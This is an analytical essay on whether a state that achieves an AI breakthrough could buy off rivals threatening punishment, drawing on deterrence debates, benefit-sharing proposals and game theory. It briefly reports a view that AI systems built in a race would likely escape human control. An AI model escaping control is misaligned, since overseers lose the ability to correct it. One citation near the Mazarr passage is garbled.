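# Buying off would-be punishers with shared benefits after an AI breakthrough

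## The threat to punish an AI bid, and the offer that could undo it

Some strategists expect that one state may build artificial intelligence (AI) so far ahead of everyone else's that no other state could stand up to it. The other states would have reason to prevent this, and could try to deter the leading state by threatening it with losses. The leading state may be able to counter such threats by offering the other states a share of the benefits.

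A rival threatens to punish the leader if it makes a bid for a commanding advantage through AI. If the leader goes ahead and succeeds, it can then offer the rival money, technology or a promise of safety worth more to the rival than carrying out the threat. Both governments could foresee this offer from the start, so the threat deters the leader less than its size would suggest.

Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose punishment would cost the leader 100 and would leave the rival, after its own share of the damage, in a position worth 10. Giving in for nothing would leave the rival with 4, so it prefers to punish and the threat is real. A payment of 7 would bring the rival to 11, though, and the leader would much rather lose 7 than 100. A leader that can count on this deal weighs the prize of dominance against a bill of 7. (Had the rival preferred giving in for nothing, its threat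 would have been empty already and the leader could have kept its money.)

A buy-off is an offer, made after the breakthrough, that leaves the rival better off accepting than punishing. *Winning arms races* presses advocates of an AI race to say what they would do after winning it. One possibility it briefly mentions is sharing the technology with China's ruling party, or licensing it to them, "to buy them off".

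### Winning, and winning at no cost

A state that leads in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it can get its way against any rival and keep that position. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in 2014 for an advantage sufficient to achieve "complete world domination", a definition quoted in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*. In the usual account, a state gains this advantage by automating AI research. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how a small lead could then widen fast, and how its owner could turn it into economic and eventually military superiority. ASI is artificial superintelligence, a system that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important field.

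The case for a buy-off depends on a distinction drawn by Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. A state with a decisive advantage has almost no chance of failing to get what it wants. A state with an "overwhelming" advantage also loses almost nothing in getting it. If the advantage is only decisive, the state can still benefit from paying its rival to avoid a confrontation. In Delaney's examples, a confrontation between the United States and China could pull resources away from an American industrial boom, forfeit the gains from trade and, if some of China's nuclear weapons survived, put American cities at risk. A self-interested leader would pay no more than it is worth to avoid those harms. With an overwhelming advantage that amount is about zero, so anything the rival receives is a gift.

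In the discussion beneath *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a post on whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrents, its author says that the size of the lead needed before fighting seems worthwhile depends on what the leader cares about. A state that values its civilians will strike only if it can win with almost no losses, while a government or AI system that is indifferent to losses needs a much smaller lead. If that is right, a democracy has more reason to share the benefits with would-be punishers than a ruthless autocracy with the same technology.

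A leader also has a reason not to buy off a rival even when a fight would be expensive. Delaney notes that a rival left intact might catch up later and become dangerous again, so the leader may want to disempower it, at least partly, while it can. The leader therefore has to weigh that risk, as well as the money it would hand over, when considering a buy-off.

### Denial, punishment and credibility

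The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on the dangers of superintelligence, distinguishes two forms of deterrence in *Refining MAIM* (2025). Deterrence by denial means making an act likely to fail, as when a state arms an ally so that an invasion would stall. Deterrence by punishment means threatening retaliation that would leave the aggressor worse off even if the act succeeded, as when governments promise sanctions against an invader.

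A threat of either kind has to be credible, and MIRI splits credibility into capability and will. A state has the capability if it has the technical means to carry out its threat, and the will if it is resolved to use them despite the harm to itself.

A buy-off aims to reduce a rival's willingness to punish the leader, not its ability to do so. Punishment is vulnerable to buy-offs because it usually hurts the punisher too, and because once the leader has its breakthrough, punishing it may do nothing to reverse that. The rival would be harming itself to carry out a threat that had already failed to deter the leader. Denial is much less vulnerable, because by the time the leader has anything to share, an attempt to stop the project has already succeeded or failed.

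### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known scheme for deterring an AI bid appears to rely on denial. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name that echoes mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. Each great power watches the others' AI projects and sabotages any that seems to be heading for dominance before it gets there. Since every government expects this, none should start a bid.

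In MIRI's account, the sabotage escalates from covert interference to open cyberattacks and physical strikes, and finally to broader hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. The clearest trigger is what Hendrycks calls an intelligence recursion, in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human involvement.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) insist that this is preemption, not retaliation, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that the scheme does not depend on being attacked first, and that it can deter even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage.

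If sabotage reliably worked, there would be no breakthrough to share and so no need for a buy-off. MIRI doubts that it would work. Developers can restart a damaged training run from an earlier copy. Even Stuxnet, a computer worm that succeeded in destroying centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. Delay alone also seems unlikely to deter a government that expects to dominate the world once it succeeds. MIRI therefore concludes that MAIM would probably have to rely on deterrence by punishment, using the top steps of its escalation ladder, where harm spreads beyond the AI project.

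Hendrycks and Khoja fairly reply that, at present, frontier data centres are too big and too hot to hide easily underground, security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. MIRI's evidence that sabotage only causes delay comes partly from tabletop exercises, which MIRI admits are a limited sample. But blocking chips for months or years is also a delay, and punishment becomes relevant again when we ask what the attacker would do once it ends.

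Delaney estimates a 70 per cent or so chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence, a 60 per cent chance that China would then attack hard enough to set American development back at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives roughly a 25 per cent chance that all three happen. The figures are one analyst's guesses, and he treats the three steps as largely independent. A believable offer of shared benefits would lower the first two probabilities, since a China that expected to keep its sovereignty and gain from American technology would have less to fear and less reason to attack.

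Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research institute, would rather go back to the nuclear original. In Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*|Promoting Stability

He proposes that states keep many different means of retaliation, so that no attacker could expect to get away with an assault driven by superintelligence. This is punishment in the full sense, but only an attack would trigger it, so a leader that reached its breakthrough and then offered payment without attacking anyone would not face retaliation.

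### Before the breakthrough and after it

The rival might launch a preventive attack on the leader's data centres before the leader has superintelligence or anything made with it. To avert the attack, the leader can only promise how it will behave once it is far stronger. Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do beforehand that would bind it afterwards, because ordinary international pressure no longer works on a state with a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja think American assurances of peaceful use would not reassure Russia, for example.

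After the breakthrough, the leader can deliver medicines, computing power or cash before asking the rival to stand down, so the rival can inspect what it has received while it still holds its threat. But a guarantee that the leader will not overthrow the rival's government is still a promise, and it covers years in which the rival may no longer be able to retaliate.

This gives a rival a reason to act before the breakthrough if it expects to give in afterwards but doubts that the leader will keep its word for long. The expectation of a buy-off could therefore weaken the threat of punishment and strengthen the case for preventive attack. Hendrycks and Khoja already think that states with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting a rival's project or stealing its models.

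Acting early also requires noticing a rival's progress in time, which may be hard. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, points out that a government counting chips and data centres can miss an advance in algorithms, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed far less infrastructure than American models. A state that had planned to prevent a breakthrough could discover it too late to do anything but punish the leader, and the leader would make its offer to a state in that position.

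### Whether the rival could still punish

All of this supposes that a rival can still hurt the leader after the breakthrough. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of the race, takes the opposite view: the first state to reach artificial general intelligence dominates the other in every domain, and no credible second strike remains. The model contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a first strike is worth launching only if the prize V exceeds

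(I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I is a cost the attacker bears either way. If I is zero and D is 100, a 90 per cent chance of disarming the enemy justifies the strike for any prize above about 11, while at 50 per cent the prize has to exceed 100. The prospect of retaliation deters the attacker, but the model leaves it out of the AI race, so the leader faces no punishment that it would need to buy off.

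According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear state's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. Whether AI could do that is disputed. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who work on technology and national security, told 80,000 Hours in March 2026 that they think nuclear deterrence will probably survive. An attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and silos all at once, without a rehearsal, and a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. They acknowledge that very fast AI progress could create periods of vulnerability before the other side adapts.

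Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is less reassured. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold, making the satellites, underwater drones and interceptors needed for a disarming strike affordable. In his example, a missile costs $1 million, and the cost of the interceptor that stops it falls from $10 million to $100,000. That is a hundredfold fall, whereas the tenfold fall he forecasts would only bring the interceptor's cost down to the missile's. His broader point, that missile defence could become too cheap for its cost to protect the weaker side, does not depend on these figures.

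Even on Pimpale's account, the leader would need time to build all this. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* cites the Trump administration's estimate of three years for Golden Dome, its planned missile shield, and calls that estimate generous. Until construction is finished, the leader would have its breakthrough but still be exposed to the rival's arsenal, so buying the rival off would be worthwhile.

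How much a leading state would offer its rivals would depend on a long-running disagreement among nuclear strategists, which Winter-Levy describes. Most academics hold that if even a tenth of Russian or Chinese warheads got through, the result would be devastating, so partial success at disarming an enemy means little. American policy has long been based on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A state that took the American policy view would reduce its offer as its defences improved, while one that agreed with the academics would have reason to keep offering benefits until it was sure it could destroy every enemy submarine.

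## What AI strategists have proposed that a leader share with its rivals

AI strategists have suggested that a leader could offer others cash, medicines, access to AI models, military protection and promises to leave a government alone. Most were working on other problems, such as winning allies, slowing a dangerous race or helping poor countries, so their proposals need some adapting to fit a hostile state that can still do damage.

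### A deal once the lead is clear

Some advocates of an American race to superintelligence want the United States to offer China and other adversaries a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. It would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of the technology. In return, they would accept limits on its spread and a common set of safety rules. The adversaries would sign because they could no longer win, and the United States would do so because a rival about to lose might otherwise make a last attempt to wreck American AI projects.

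This proposal is close to an open call for a buy-off. Its advocates compare it with the nuclear bargain, in which the United States helped other countries with peaceful nuclear technology and they agreed not to build weapons, an arrangement backed by American military power.

However, the leader has to make the offer while the rival knows that it has lost but can still do serious harm, and that period might be short. The same advocates expect that a lead of a couple of years, perhaps only months, would let the United States find enemy submarines, disable nuclear forces and win without significant casualties. A leader in that position would have an overwhelming advantage, which Delaney distinguishes from a merely decisive one, and would not need to buy off its rivals. Much earlier than that, the rival would still think it could catch up.

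These advocates also dismiss arms control before the breakthrough, because a state could gain so much by secretly breaking a treaty that nobody could rely on one. But a winner's promise of non-interference looks even less reliable, because the winner would have less reason to worry about a rival catching up than a state that breaks a treaty during the race.

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) suggest a more cautious version in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*. If the United States used its lead and its hold on the chip supply chain to become extremely dominant in AI, they write, it might share some benefits with competitor states on strict conditions, to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests would survive. They warn that this would be harder, both politically and for security, than sharing with anyone else. The arrangement amounts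 to a buy-off, although they do not call it one or mention a threat of punishment.

Other strategists would share benefits with allies first. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants democracies to form what he calls an "entente". Current Affairs, a magazine hostile to the idea, describes it as a strategic alliance of democracies against autocracies. The physicist Max Tegmark, another critic, says the strategy is gaining ground in American and allied security circles. Whether an entente would protect its members from punishment depends on what it offers the states outside it, because a would-be punisher that receives no benefits has no benefits to lose.

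### What could be on offer

Michel Justen set out a long menu of possible offers on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he posts as michel (2024), in *Sharing the AI Windfall*. He sorts them into four overlapping kinds:

- Money and resources, such as aid, modern power grids or a percentage of the profits of an AI-driven index.
- Access to frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models or the computing power to run them.
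- National security, such as protection in a war, defences against biological weapons or help against terrorists.
- Seats at the table, such as a part in testing new models or in deciding when to release them.

A few items fit none of these. For example, the United States could give assurances about how it would treat particular people, such as another country's party leaders. This seems well suited to a buy-off because the United States would give up very little, and the assurances would protect the people deciding whether to retaliate.

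The leader can adjust AI access more finely than anything else it might offer. In Justen's scheme, the United States could share models one to three generations behind its best, or narrow models that handle only healthcare or logistics. It could filter the answers, monitor the users, slow the system down and cut off access at any time. These restrictions protect the leader but make the offer less valuable to a rival that expects relations to worsen.

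A leader could still offer its rivals AI services that they lack. Dennis and colleagues report that in January 2025 ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, the chatbots of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, were officially unavailable in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. But a government might have to reverse its own policies to make such an offer, since the United States has also been restricting China's access to advanced AI chips.

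Justen points out that the gains from AI may go mainly to private companies, which would leave Washington with more tax revenue but little to bargain with. His more ambitious proposals assume that the government and the leading laboratories work closely together.

### Sharing benefits and sharing power

Justen distinguishes benefit-sharing from power-sharing. Benefit-sharing gives others some of the gains from AI without much changing who holds power, while power-sharing gives them capabilities or control they could use against the giver. A monitored account on an American chatbot is a benefit. Power includes offensive weapons, a veto over the release of new models, and a copy of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which lets the recipient run the model without anyone's permission. He admits the line is fuzzy, since a very large payment that the giver can't take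 back would also shift power.

He thinks benefits alone may not persuade China to give up its most advanced AI work. After China made this major concession, the United States could break the agreement and keep the technology for itself. China might fear this and prefer to attack American data centres while it still could.

In the invented example from the beginning, the rival wanted a payment of more than 6. If the rival thinks there is an even chance that the leader will never pay, the leader has to promise more than 12. A payment that the leader cannot take back would need to be only half as large, but it might leave the rival strong enough to cause trouble later.

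Benefits can also give the leader leverage over whoever accepts them. Dennis and colleagues point out that a country that has built its plans around shared AI is worse off than before if the supplier withdraws it. They mean poorer countries, but a great power that ran its hospitals or factories on a rival's models would face the same problem. A government that foresaw this might insist on cash, or on models it could run at home.

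Justen mostly proposes deals to be made before a breakthrough. In one, the United States gives competitors narrow AI systems useful mainly for defence, and in return they commit to stop some high-risk AI development and not to steal American models. Allies such as Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, get protection and money in return for supplying what the American project needs. The aim is to give the United States a comfortable lead, so that it has time for safety work. Justen doesn't propose using these benefits to buy off would-be punishers, but a leader could offer them for that purpose.

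### Sharing with countries that threaten nobody

Much of the writing on sharing AI's benefits concerns states too weak to punish a leader. In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) focus on the billions of people, especially in poorer countries, whom AI may leave behind. Dennis and colleagues focus mainly on economic growth in such countries and their ability to develop their own technology.

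The great powers have made offers to these countries too. Dennis and colleagues note that China's Global AI Governance Initiative names "shared benefits" as one of its three fundamental principles, and that China has promised poorer countries infrastructure and access to AI products. The United States has pledged $100 million through a partnership with similar aims. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* compares this to foreign aid, with two donors competing for influence and recipients under pressure to choose between them. China has thus publicly presented itself as a giver of benefits. We can infer little from this about what it would accept from an American government that had just won the race, and it might find receiving benefits humiliating if it wants to be a donor.

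Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) make a purely moral case for sharing. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, they argue that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who contributed nothing to it. They treat a say in how the technology is governed as a separate right, so their central claim supports sharing benefits but does not settle whether power should be shared.

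A leader that accepted this argument would send medicines to its rival's citizens no matter what their government threatened. This could make it harder to buy off that government, because the leader can't bribe it with something it will receive anyway. The medicines would discourage punishment only if punishing the leader would interrupt deliveries, as a war probably would.

### Technology in exchange for staying out of the race

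Stafford and Trager (2022) argue in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, that a leader can get a lagging state to stop competing by sharing technology in cases where offering money would fail. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power under a treaty that forbids most of them to build nuclear weapons.

Paying the laggard in instalments fails because the leader will eventually be so far ahead that the laggard can no longer race effectively, and the leader will then have no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal at the start. A single large payment fails because the laggard can take the money and keep racing unless some higher authority enforces the contract.

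Stafford and Trager compare these deals using a game between two states, played over many periods. In each period, a state can do research at a cost of 1, which may produce a discovery. Each discovery has some chance of being the breakthrough that ends the race. A discovery is worth α per period to a state if only that state has it, and α/2 to each if both do. After the breakthrough, the winner gains τ per period and the other state loses κ. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both states.

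Under a sharing deal, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader discovers something new, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, both go back to racing and never cooperate again.

In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, α is 0.9, so sharing a discovery lowers the leader's payoff by 0.45 per period and raises the laggard's by 0.45. The breakthrough raises the winner's payoff by 1 per period and lowers the loser's by 4. If the laggard is one discovery behind, it prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. If it is three or more behind, the leader refuses to share because it will probably win anyway. Both prefer the deal only when the gap is two. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, and it appears when the stakes of the breakthrough are high and ordinary AI advances are fairly valuable. When ordinary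 advances are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without being offered anything.

The deal holds because the laggard can always start racing again. Once the leader has its breakthrough, a rival no longer has that option. The model ends at this point, with neither state able to make another move, so it includes neither punishment nor an offer to prevent it.

The argument against instalments still applies after the breakthrough, because a leader that no longer fears its rival will stop sharing. So does the result that a leader will keep sharing, however far behind the laggard falls, if accidents caused by the laggard would harm the leader enough. The stronger side keeps sharing because the weaker side can hurt it. After a breakthrough, a surviving nuclear arsenal could give the weaker side that ability, which suggests that a buy-off would last about as long as the arsenal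 did.

Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing technology may also narrow the gap enough to tempt a lagging state into a race it would otherwise have avoided. Stafford and Trager's leader avoids this by releasing only older discoveries, and only as fast as it makes new ones.

### Sharing before anyone has a breakthrough

*AI 2040*, a detailed scenario by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposes sharing much earlier. Its Plan A is a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments hold back superintelligence, which would have arrived in 2030, for ten years. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), which reported the plan's release in July, the plan rests on the view that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor to the scenario, describes a joint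 system of AI regulation with China as the linchpin. Without one, American officials would fear that China would continue its research if the United States slowed down alone.

*AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) summarises an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the AI 2027 scenario. Under his plan, governments would forbid the rapid bursts of progress that come from automating AI research. Developers would publish how they train their models, and companies in several countries would be free to catch up with the leaders.

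The last part of the plan deals with cheating by giving each side a way to destroy the data centres that the other has built since signing. The world's computing power might grow tenfold or a hundredfold while the agreement lasted, so if it collapsed without this safeguard, the renewed race would be faster than the one it had prevented. Each side might hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres. Alternatively, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without bloodshed and with less danger of starting a world war.

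This is an extreme form of power-sharing, since each government gives its rival a weapon against its own AI industry. It would make deterrence by denial much more effective, and if nobody reached a breakthrough alone, there would be nobody to buy off. But the leading state would have to give up its chance of dominance. Kokotajlo expects it to do so out of fear for its own safety, because he thinks AI systems built in a race would more likely than not escape human control. He compares this with the restraint nuclear powers accepted in the non-proliferation treaty, but notes that nuclear weapons are far less dangerous to their owners than AI would be. A leader that did not share his fear would have much less reason to sign.

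A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objects that a government that took superintelligence seriously enough to make a deal with China over it would be unlikely to leave the technology in private hands. If so, Plan A's mix of competing companies might not survive, although a government that owned the technology would find it easier to give some away.

The people who proposed the plan put the chance of anything like it happening at 5 to 20 per cent. Delaney's estimate for the rival scheme, in which Chinese threats or sabotage slow American AI, comes to about 25 per cent. Combining different people's guesses is crude, but even if the two outcomes never overlapped, there would be at least a 55 per cent chance that neither happened. In some of those cases, nobody gains a decisive advantage. In the others, a leader might make a breakthrough and face an angry rival without an agreement.

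### Whether reassurance could work

Hendrycks and Khoja expect rivals to distrust a leader's assurances, so they want threats of sabotage to come first and cooperation to grow out of them. They argue that wary governments would reject a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop violations. Once each side could disable the other's projects, both would have a reason to accept inspections of data centres and then firmer agreements. A buy-off would have to win the rival's trust after the threat of sabotage had already failed to prevent the breakthrough.

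Delaney writes that history gives reason to distrust the United States, which has sometimes pursued regime change against governments that challenged its core interests. Even so, his advice to people who would rather see America race than be held back by sabotage includes looking for commitments that convince China, "hopefully rightly", that the United States does not plan to crush it.

Delaney puts the chance of a Chinese attack at 60 per cent. If a believable promise halved that, the chance that sabotage or the threat of it would hold America back would fall from about 25 per cent to about 13, even before America had shared anything. The halving is only an illustration, however, and Delaney doubts that the United States could make a binding promise of this sort.

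Mazarr takes a gentler approach in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He wants the United States and China to formally commit not to attack each other's AI programmes. He also wants the United States to use its new capabilities with visible restraint, so that other countries do not conclude that it means to subjugate them. He concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough, and treats these promises as a base for further confidence-building.

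Mazarr's plan can start small because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many uneven steps. If he is right, a leader could build up a record of restraint while its rival was still able to respond. He adds that, according to most reports, Chinese experts regard the contest as gradual, see no moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching, and think that putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. A government with that view would feel little urgency to make threats or bargain over them. If the breakthrough then came suddenly, that government would have no record of American restraint to go by and might receive only one serious offer.

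Justen thinks a track record, treaties and international inspections could make American promises more believable for now. Like Delaney, he expects these measures to fail once the leader has a decisive advantage, and he doesn't offer a solution to that problem.

He also notes that if states expect the United States to pay them to slow down their AI programmes, they may first speed them up to gain bargaining power. Similarly, a rival that expected to be paid for not punishing the leader could have a reason to build more missiles or prepare worse cyberattacks, so that the leader had to pay more. An expected buy-off might then deter the leader more than the earlier arithmetic suggested, because the leader would have to pay more than 7. It would also leave the world with more weapons if the bargaining failed.

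## What game theory says about threats when an offer is expected

A leader considering a bid for dominance has to guess what its rival will do once the bid succeeds. Game theorists approach such guesses with backward induction. They work out what the last player to act would do in each position it might face, then what the player before it would do knowing that, and so on back to the first move. This works when the game has a definite end and the players can see each other's earlier moves.

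### Selten's test of a threat

The encyclopedia article *Subgame Perfection* explains the method with a firm deciding whether to enter a market that another firm already occupies. The established firm threatens a price war. If the newcomer believes the threat, it stays out and the established firm never has to fight. Economists call this pair of plans a Nash equilibrium because neither firm could do better by changing only its own plan. But a price war would cost the established firm more than sharing the market, so it would share if the newcomer did enter. A newcomer that works this out has no reason to stay away.

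In 1965 the German economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test, which requires a plan to be the player's best choice at every point where the player might have to act, including points that nobody expects to reach. An equilibrium that passes is called "subgame perfect". The threatened price war fails this test because the established firm would not want to carry it out.

A threat to punish an AI bid might pass this test if the rival could only punish or give in. The same threat may fail if the leader can make an offer, because the rival could then accept the offer instead of punishing.

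### A worked example

These numbers are illustrative and use a single unit that both governments value. Without a bid, both states stay at 0. A successful bid raises the leader's payoff to 100 and lowers the rival's to -30. Punishment then lowers the leader's payoff by 120. It also lowers the rival's by 20, but the rival values the result at 35 because it regains some of its position, protects its reputation and takes revenge.

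Suppose nobody can make an offer. After the leader bids, the rival can give in and stay at -30, or punish and finish at -15. It punishes, which leaves the leader at -20. The leader foresees this and does not bid.

Now suppose the leader can offer a payment before the rival acts. The rival does better to accept than to punish if the payment is more than 15. The leader would rather pay anything up to 120 than take the punishment. Once the leader has bid, both therefore prefer any payment between 15 and 120 to punishment. But the leader can also choose not to bid, so it bids only if it expects to pay less than 100.

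| What happens | Leader | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| No bid | 0 | 0 |
| Bid, and the rival gives in for nothing | 100 | -30 |
| Bid, and the rival punishes | -20 | -15 |
| Bid, and the leader pays 15 | 85 | -15 |
| Bid, and the leader pays 67.5 | 32.5 | 37.5 |
| Bid, and the leader pays 100 | 0 | 70 |
| Bid, and the leader pays 120 | -20 | 90 |

At a price of 15, the threat halves the rival's loss from the bid but does not prevent the bid. At the midpoint of 67.5, the rival ends up well ahead of where it started and should welcome the bid. Any price between 30 and 100 leaves both states better off than if there had been no bid. The threat deters the leader from bidding only if the leader expects to pay 100 or more.

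When the rival expects an offer, its threat to punish becomes a way to claim a share of the benefits, and whether the threat still deters the leader's bid depends on who sets that share. If the rival punishes, the leader loses 120 and the rival gains a net 15, for a combined loss of 105. A deal avoids that loss and lets the two states divide the 105. The threat deters the bid only if the rival can take at least 85 of the 105, or about 81 per cent.

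If punishing were worth only 10 to the rival but cost 20, the threat would not be credible even before anyone made an offer. The rival could make it credible by paying most of the cost early, for example by stockpiling goods for a trade war. If it had already spent 15 of the 20, punishing would cost only another 5 and would be worthwhile. The leader would then have to pay at least 5, and at the new midpoint it would pay 62.5.

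The example assumes that each government knows what the other wants, and that the rival has no doubt that the leader will pay.

### Who sets the price

If the leader can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it will offer slightly more than 15. If the rival can make one, it will ask for slightly less than 120, and the leader, expecting this, will not bid. John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining predicts the midpoint when neither side has this kind of advantage.

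The general rule is short. Let V be the value of the prize to the leader, C the damage that punishment would do to it, and N what the rival would gain from punishing after its own costs. In the example V is 100, C is 120 and N is 15. The two sides can settle at any price between N and C. If the rival gets a share s of the gap between them, the leader pays

N + s(C − N)

and bids only if this is less than V.

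With an even split, a rival that expected to be bought off would have to be able to do damage of 185 before the leader gave up the bid, compared with 120 for a rival that expected to carry out its threat. It would therefore need a much larger arsenal. But if the leader can dictate the price, s is zero and more weapons make no difference. The leader would then give up the bid only if the rival wanted punishment enough to raise N from 15 to 100.

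Delay would probably favour the leader, because the damage it has to fear falls as it builds missile defences. Once that damage is down to 40, the midpoint settlement is 27.5, which no longer covers the rival's loss of 30. The leader therefore has a reason to prolong the talks, and the rival has a reason to set a short deadline. But a deadline is itself a threat to punish, and the leader may doubt that the rival would give up a good settlement because it was a week late.

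### Buying several rivals one by one

A leader may face many rivals. What it then has to pay depends on whether each of them can hurt it alone.

Suppose seven states could each do damage of 120 and would each gain 15 from doing so. Even a leader that could dictate the price would have to pay all seven, a total of 105, and the bid would no longer be worth making. Several nuclear powers with arsenals that could survive an attack would be in roughly this position.

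Trade sanctions are different because they usually need many countries to take part. In *Naked Exclusion*, Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1991) studied a similar problem in business, where a monopolist asks its customers to sign contracts not to buy from competitors. According to a long-standing argument, this could not be profitable, because customers lose more from monopoly prices than the monopolist gains and so would demand more for their signatures than it could afford.

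That argument fails if a competitor needs a minimum number of customers to survive. In their example, there are 100 customers and a competitor needs 15, so the monopolist only has to sign up 86. A customer who expects the others to sign also expects that no competitor will appear, so it gains nothing by refusing and will sign for almost no payment. The customers would be better off if they all refused, but none can bring that about alone.

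The same can happen to a group of would-be punishers. If five states would each gain 15 from a joint punishment that needs at least four of them, compensating all five would cost the leader 75. The leader can instead pay two of them slightly more than 15 each, about 30 in total, and pay nothing to the other three, who are too few to punish it. If each state already expects at least two of the others to accept payment, the leader can buy them off for almost nothing.

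The leader can also approach the states one at a time. The first knows that if it refuses, the leader can still buy off two of the remaining four. Its refusal would change nothing, so it accepts a token payment. The second reasons the same way, so the leader gets the two states it needs for very little.

Rasmusen and colleagues worked through a larger case in which the monopolist buys signatures in turn. It needs 90 signatures out of 100, earns an extra 10 from each customer if it keeps competitors out, and would have to pay 14 to compensate a customer in full. Compensating 90 customers would cost 1,260 and bring in only 1,000. But once it has paid the first 70 customers 14 each, or 980 in all, it can't recover that money, and keeping competitors out would earn it 300 from the 30 customers who remain. It would then be willing to spend 280 on the last 20 signatures it needs. The remaining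 customers can see this, so they sign for nothing.

The economists Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston corrected parts of this analysis in 2000. They showed that a monopolist that must make every customer the same offer succeeds only if the customers fail to coordinate. If it can make different offers, it can fully compensate some customers and exploit the rest, even when the customers coordinate well. They also found that buying customers' agreement one at a time can be even cheaper than in the 1991 analysis. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) accepted the corrections in a reply also titled *Naked Exclusion*, but noted that such contracts work only under limited conditions.

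Unlike the monopolist, the leader could afford to compensate all five states, since it would pay 75 to avoid a loss of 120. Splitting up its opponents lowers the price of a deal it could have made anyway.

A court can hold a customer to a signed contract, but a government that has taken money to stay out of a sanctions campaign can still join it later. The leader might therefore have to pay in instalments to keep each state out.

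Rivals could defend themselves by agreeing to accept only a common offer. Landeo and Spier's *Naked Exclusion* (2009) tested the customers' problem in a laboratory experiment. When the seller had to make every customer the same offer, letting customers talk to each other made exclusion less likely and the offers more generous. Among customers who could talk, exclusion was more likely if the seller could offer them different terms. Talking among themselves may therefore not protect the rivals if the leader can still negotiate with each of them separately.

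Ali, Miller and Yang (2017), in *Renegotiation-Proof Multilateral Enforcement*, are more hopeful about joint punishment. In their models, a player who cheats one partner faces punishment from many. If everyone can see what everyone else does, the chance to renegotiate does not weaken this punishment. Even when dealings are private, separate renegotiations do not weaken it if one central player faces many others who can talk to each other. This suggests that an alliance against a leader should make its members disclose their dealings with the leader. But such models describe partners who expect to keep dealing with each other, and a decisive advantage might end that relationship.

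### Punishments that survive renegotiation

A punishment that would hurt both sides gives them a reason to talk before it happens. Economists study this as renegotiation, in which the sides replace an agreed penalty with a new deal. The classic treatment, Farrell and Maskin's *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (1989), considers two players who meet repeatedly with no fixed end.

One example is a repeated version of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players get 2 if they both cooperate and 0 if they both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 3 and the other player gets -1. The usual way to sustain cooperation is to threaten that if either player cheats once, neither will ever cooperate again.

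This threat passes Selten's test, because a player who expects the other to cheat forever can do no better than cheat too. But once someone has cheated, both players face getting 0 in every later round when they could each get 2. If they can talk, they will probably agree to cooperate again. A player who expects this has little to fear from cheating.

Farrell and Maskin therefore require a plan to be weakly renegotiation-proof, meaning that the players never reach a point where both would gain by switching to what the plan prescribes at some other point. A plan that starts with cooperation and moves to permanent mutual cheating fails this condition, because both players would rather go back to cooperating.

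Eric van Damme showed in *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* that cooperation can survive such a condition if the players are patient enough. Farrell had suspected in 1983 that no cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma could. In van Damme's solution, the victim profits from the punishment. After cheating, the guilty player has to cooperate for a while and let the victim cheat. The victim gets 3 in each of these rounds instead of the usual 2, so it does not want to forgive early. The guilty player accepts its -1 because refusing would start the punishment again. With these payoffs, one round of punishment is enough if each player values the next round at least a third as much as the present one.

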